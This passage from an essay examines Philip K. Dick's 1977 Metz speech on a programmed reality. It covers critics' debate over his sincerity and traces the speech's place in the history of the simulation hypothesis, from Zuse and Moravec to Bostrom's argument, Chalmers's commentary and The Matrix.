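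Dick admitted that he had no proof, writing that his claims "can neither be proved nor can they even be made to sound rational". He gave the same problem to a character in the unfinished *VALIS*, a government researcher who believes in a vast intelligence that disguises itself as ordinary objects and who, by his own hypothesis, cannot detect it. The admission is honest, but it fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where Dick calls for witnesses and presents himself as one.

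### Did he mean it?

In the essay, Dick asks his audience to "please take my word on it that I am not joking". Yet earlier he says that nobody in his right mind believes in alternate universes, and suggests imagining that they exist "just for fun". He also makes up a newspaper headline about an author who claims to have seen God but can't say what he saw. He jokes and qualifies his claims most often while explaining the theory, and mostly stops when he turns to his own memories.

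In his 1980 introduction to the story collection *The Golden Man*, Dick wrote that the speech "typically, made no sense whatever" and that something went haywire in his brain when he wrote speeches. He joked that he must imagine he was Zoroaster, the ancient Persian prophet, bringing news of God. He was mocking himself as a speaker and did not say that he had invented the memories, so this is less of a retraction than it sounds. He published *VALIS* in 1981 and kept writing notes on the visions until he died in 1982.

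John Brunner never decided whether Dick was deluded or joking, and critics have disagreed. Eric Rabkin argued that Dick had gone insane around the time of *VALIS*, and Umberto Rossi rejected this. Lawrence Sutin, in his introduction to *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick*, says there can be no proof either way. Most of the psychiatrists and psychologists who treated Dick thought him neurotic in some form, but at least one found him quite normal. According to *Techgnosis*, Sutin considers temporal lobe epilepsy the likeliest physical explanation of the visions. Epilepsy might account for an intense feeling of familiarity, but nobody can examine Dick now to confirm the diagnosis.

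Sutin thinks that Dick tried one theory after another and "held to none", though he could sound convinced for as long as an idea interested him. Dick's later work supports this. In the 1977 essay, God outplays his opponent at every move, but in "Cosmogony and Cosmology", written in 1978, God has lost his memory and become the slave of something he made. If Dick had been sure of what he saw in March 1974, he would hardly have changed his account of God so much within a year. He could still have been sincere at Metz, since he might have been certain that something had happened to him but much less certain what it was.

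Suvin is less interested in whether Dick believed his theology than in what it shows about society. He accepts that Dick may at times have been psychotic, but thinks the novels are too controlled to be treated as symptoms. He reads the gods and hidden worlds of the late fiction as a coded way of writing about power and suffering in the America of Dick's time. This reading works well for the essay because it explains why a theory about the structure of time should depend on the fall of Richard Nixon. On this reading, Track A depicts what Dick feared his country was becoming.

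Suvin also objects to the late novels on political grounds. He argues that only groups and classes of people change reality, whereas Dick tends to rely on miracles. The essay is open to the same criticism. Dick gives the secret Christians and the protesters some credit for defeating tyranny, but the Programmer provides the decisive help.

However, the social reading leaves out too much of what Dick intended. He insists that the Kingdom of God is an actual place, and he says his visitor recognised his fiction as true in a "real, literal, and physical sense".

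## The speech in the history of the simulation hypothesis

The idea that our world might be running on a computer predates Dick's speech. A character in a short story had raised the possibility by 1960, and in 1969 a German engineer proposed a physical theory in which the universe is a computation. But Dick may have been the first person to tell the public, as fact, that somebody was programming the world they lived in.

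### Computed worlds before Metz

People doubted the reality of the world long before computers existed. In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) starts with the Chinese thinker Zhuangzi, who dreamed around 300 BC that he was a butterfly and woke unsure whether he was a butterfly dreaming of being Zhuangzi. Chalmers also retells the Hindu tale of the sage Narada, to whom the god Vishnu gives a second life as a queen. He treats such stories as ancient counterparts of virtual worlds, "minus the computer".

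The earliest modern candidate Chalmers finds is James Gunn's story "The Naked Sky" (1955). Its characters have apparently destroyed the machines that keep people in perfect dreams, and they realise they can never be sure they aren't still inside one. Gunn does not describe the machines as computers, but David Duncan's "The Immortals" (1960) explicitly involves a computer. Two scientists enter its prediction of life a hundred years ahead and barely get out. After they switch it off, one wonders "of whose computer we're a part right now".

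The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whom Dick had reported to the FBI as a committee rather than one person, wrote several stories about artificial worlds. In one from the early 1960s, a Professor Corcoran keeps iron boxes, each containing an electronic brain that lives a full life on recorded sensations. Corcoran suspects that he is a box in somebody else's laboratory. "Non Serviam" (1971) is closer to Dick's theology. In it, a scientist who has created thinking beings inside a computer listens to them argue about whether they owe their maker anything. Lem did not present either story as a fact about our own world.

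In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), a company simulates a whole community of people for market research, and one of its scientists discovers that his own world is also a simulation. An early sign is that a colleague vanishes and nobody else remembers him. Ten years later, in *Flow My Tears*, Dick wrote about a television star who wakes up to find that the whole country has forgotten him. Dick explains in the essay that the plot disguised a hypothesis that if a whole population can forget one thing overnight, it can forget far more important things. Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed Galouye's novel for German television as *World on a Wire* in 1973, four years before the Metz festival.

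The German engineer Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941. In *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space", 1969), he suggested that our universe might be a huge grid of cells, each of which is repeatedly updated based on the states of its neighbours. He offered this as an idea for physicists to pursue, not as an established fact. His theory has no programmer and no larger world containing the computer, so his universe is a computation but not a simulation of anything.

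Dick's own story "The Electric Ant" also came out in 1969. Garson Poole, a businessman, loses a hand in an accident and learns in hospital that he is a robot. He finds a punched tape in his chest that supplies everything he experiences, and begins to edit it. He punches new holes, and ducks appear in the room. When he cuts the tape, he experiences everything at once and dies, after which his secretary notices that she is fading away. Poole's tape works much like the Programmer's variables, but he edits it himself and changes only the present. The story is fiction about a robot's world, though the secretary's fading suggests that her world was on the tape as well.

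By 1977, the idea was familiar in science fiction, and Zuse had proposed a version of it as science. Dick presented it as fact, offered himself as a witness and named the programmer. Chalmers's survey includes no earlier example of this. Its significance is limited, because Dick had just warned his listeners that his topic might not exist, and believers have told the public for thousands of years that somebody runs the world. The computer was the new element, and the case that Dick was the first to make this claim rests on one sentence of the talk.

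In the 1990s the robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued for the idea without relying on visions. The writer Charles Platt (2007) reprinted part of his 1995 *Wired* interview with Moravec in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*. Moravec expected robots to re-create human history any number of times, whereas the original happened at most once. He concluded that we are much more likely to be in one of the copies than in the original, and that the chance of things being as they seem is "essentially negligible".

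### Bostrom's count of observers

Platt considers Moravec's idea identical to the one that made the philosopher Nick Bostrom famous. Both men compare many copies with one original, but Moravec assumed that the robots would make the copies, while Bostrom treated this as an open question and built his argument around it. His paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) makes an argument about our own world without asserting that we are in a simulation.

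Bostrom's subject is ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation re-creates the lives of the people who came before it, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. In simplified notation, his argument uses three quantities:

- p is the share of civilisations at our level that survive to reach the stage where they could run such simulations.
- q is the share of those civilisations that actually run them.
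- N is the average number of simulations that each of these runs.

*Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement in which Chalmers examines the argument, fills in the reasoning that Bostrom leaves out. Suppose that an average civilisation contains H people before it reaches the advanced stage, and that each simulation contains H people as well. For every civilisation there are then H unsimulated people and, on average, pqN × H simulated ones. The simulated fraction of all these people is

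f = pqNH / (pqNH + H) = pqN / (pqN + 1)

For example, if p and q are both 0.1 and N is 1,000, then 10 out of 100 civilisations reach the advanced stage, and one of those runs 1,000 ancestor simulations. There are 100 original histories and 1,000 simulated ones, so f is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

For f to stay below one half, pq must be smaller than 1/N. Bostrom expects N to be enormous because an advanced civilisation would have so much computing power. If N were a billion, f would stay below one half only if fewer than one civilisation in a billion ran simulations. He therefore concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the advanced stage, almost none of those that reach it run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. If the last is true, he says, we should believe we are in one too, because nothing in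 our experience marks us as an exception.

Chalmers is broadly sympathetic to Bostrom's argument, but he thinks there are more ways to avoid concluding that we are probably simulated than Bostrom lists. Conscious simulated people may be impossible, for instance, or advanced civilisations may avoid creating them. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has questioned the argument's final step, because someone who sees a real table arguably has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if their experiences are exactly alike. Chalmers answers with an example. If you know that nine in ten of the zebras in zoos are holograms, you can't be sure that the one in front of you is real, even if it is. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, denies that we should take seriously the possibility that we are simulated.

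### The Programmer and the simulators

The table sets Bostrom's argument beside the theory in Dick's essay.

| | Dick | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the world? | The Programmer, who is God, playing against an opponent | Members of an advanced civilisation |
| Is there an outside? | Dick is inconsistent; the Programmer acts from outside our time, but in Dick's vision of 1974 there was nothing outside the Programmer | Yes; the computer stands in another world, which may itself be a simulation |
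| Does anyone edit the past? | Yes, again and again | Simulators could, but the argument doesn't need it |
| What supports the claim? | Dick's memories and visions, and déjà vu | A count of observers |

Dick's speech and Bostrom's paper have similar ideas about editing the past. In Bostrom's paper, if people in a simulation noticed a flaw, the director could alter their brains, or go back a few seconds and run that part again. Rerunning the simulation closely resembles Dick's account of a changed variable, except that Dick's change goes back decades. But Bostrom uses the idea to explain how simulators could keep us from noticing anything, while Dick needs the changes to leave traces because the traces are his evidence.

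Chalmers gives an example that resembles Dick's about Nixon. He imagines 23rd-century historians in a world where Hillary Clinton beat Jeb Bush in 2016. To see what would have happened if she had lost, they run a simulation with a few parameters changed, and Donald Trump wins. Dick's Programmer also changes a variable and gets a different president. However, the historians are only curious, and their own history stays the same, while the Programmer wants to improve the world and makes its inhabitants live through the changed decades.

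Neither claim supports the other much. If Bostrom's fraction were 91%, we would learn nothing from it about whether anyone had changed a fact in the late 1940s, and Dick could really have remembered an abolished police state however many simulations other civilisations run.

### A simulation hypothesis or a theology?

For Chalmers, the simulation hypothesis requires that somebody designed the simulation and that we have always been in it. The filmed sentence about a computer-programmed reality comes close to that hypothesis. The essay, which lacks that sentence, is harder to classify.

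There is a fair case for counting the speech as a version of the simulation hypothesis. Dick describes historic events as a "printout" and suggests that our world may be a problem the Programmer is running. Several times he writes "he or it", as though the Programmer might not be a person. His theory has a designer and a world whose variables the designer can reset, and many people would call that a simulation. In *Reality+*, Chalmers casts Vishnu as the simulator of Narada's second life, and the Programmer seems to fit the role of simulator at least as well.

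Yet Dick uses these words to describe God. He translates a Latin prayer, "Libera me Domine", or "Deliver me, Lord", as "Extricate me, Programmer". Replacing the Programmer with God and reprogramming with providence throughout the essay would lose very little of the theory. Dick also says that the Programmer fuses his chosen world with "actual substance", which sounds more like creation than simulation. Early in the essay he describes a view he had enjoyed for several years, that God created nothing and the universe is God in disguise. He says the thought of many universes undermined this view, but in his 1974 vision there was again nothing outside the Programmer, whereas a simulation is normally distinct from whoever runs it.

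The substance of the world Dick describes may not be a serious obstacle to calling it a simulation. Chalmers argues that a table in a simulation is a real table made of bits, so a world could be both programmed and substantial. The lack of a computer is a stronger objection. If a simulation hypothesis doesn't need one, any world that depends on a god would count as a simulation, and most theology would count as early simulation theory. The essay is better described as theology in the language of computing. On that reading, Dick stated a simulation hypothesis only when he shortened the text for the city hall.

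### *The Matrix* and the online video

Many people now come to the speech through Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film *The Matrix* (1999). Its hero, Neo, learns that the world he knows is a simulation that machines feed to humans lying in pods. In one scene he sees a black cat walk past a doorway twice and mentions déjà vu. This alarms his companions, and one of them, Trinity, explains that the déjà vu is a glitch that "happens when they change something". In this case, the machines have just bricked up the building's windows.

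This is very similar to what Dick said at Metz, where he also connected déjà vu with a change in the program. But in the film nobody relives anything. The machines change the present, and the characters can confirm it by looking at the windows. The rest of the film has less in common with Dick's theory. Neo has a body outside the simulation and escapes by waking up in it, whereas the people in Dick's essay have no other bodies and no outer world to wake up in. In this respect they are more like Bostrom's simulated people. Dick uses the term "matrix world" in the essay, but he means the world with "the true core of being", which is almost the opposite of the film's Matrix.

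The resemblance between the speech and *The Matrix* does not show that the Wachowskis knew the speech. Literary Hub's *Did Philip K. Dick discover the real-life Matrix in 1977?* says it is "safe to say" that Dick's theories were a prominent inspiration for the film, but offers no evidence. It also quotes the filmed sentence and lines from the essay as if they came from a single text.

The Wachowskis could have read the essay, which was in a book by 1995. But the cat scene looks borrowed because of the computer and the term "déjà vu", which appear only in the talk. Americans had had few chances to hear the talk outside the broadcasts on KPFA. The film shows a different source, Neo's copy of *Simulacra and Simulation* by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard.

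It is more plausible that *The Matrix* owes a general debt to Dick's fiction, because Hollywood had already adapted some of it. In *Total Recall* (1990), which expands one of his stories, a doctor offers the hero a red pill that will supposedly return him to reality. Neo also takes a red pill to leave the Matrix. The resemblance doesn't prove a debt, and the screenwriters of *Total Recall*, not Dick, came up with its pill.

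The philosophers who took up the idea after *The Matrix* did not rely on Dick. In a May 2003 newspaper article, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom called the film's story of machines that farm people for power "ridiculous" and presented his own scenario as more plausible. His academic paper that year cites Moravec for an estimate of the brain's computing power but does not mention Dick. Chalmers came to the subject through the film, whose makers invited philosophers to write for its official website.

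Chalmers's history of the idea goes from Fassbinder's 1973 film straight to 1999 and leaves out the speech. Dick's name comes up a few pages earlier, but only because Chalmers quotes Ursula Le Guin on science fiction as a kind of thought experiment. Chalmers discusses *Total Recall* in his opening chapter without naming Dick, and he doesn't mention Dick in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Leaving out a speech is reasonable because his survey covers stories and films, but readers never learn that Dick put the idea forward in earnest.

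Rizwan Virk, a computer scientist and video-game developer, gives Dick a much larger part. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2019) he quotes the sentence from Metz and treats Dick as a forerunner. In *The Simulated Multiverse* (2021) he uses Dick's changed variables to discuss the "Mandela effect", in which many people share a false memory, for example, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Dick would have welcomed such people as witnesses. Ordinary errors of memory can also explain these shared memories, and the reports of people who compare their memories online are not independent.

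Rodney Ascher's documentary *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2021) includes an interview with Bostrom and returns throughout to the footage of Dick at Metz. Ascher also interviews people who believe they are living in a simulation, several of whom appear as animated characters. They describe coincidences and strange experiences from their own lives, so their reasons are much closer to Dick's than to Bostrom's.

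The speech also circulates independently of the film. In August 2021 a user of the community site MetaFilter posted *overlapping Earths along whose linking axis a person can somehow move* (2021), with links to two versions of the video, one with the interpreter cut out. The post takes its title from the essay and refers readers to that longer text, which headlines about *The Matrix* rarely do. It also repeats Harlan Ellison's remark about the stunned audience without naming him.
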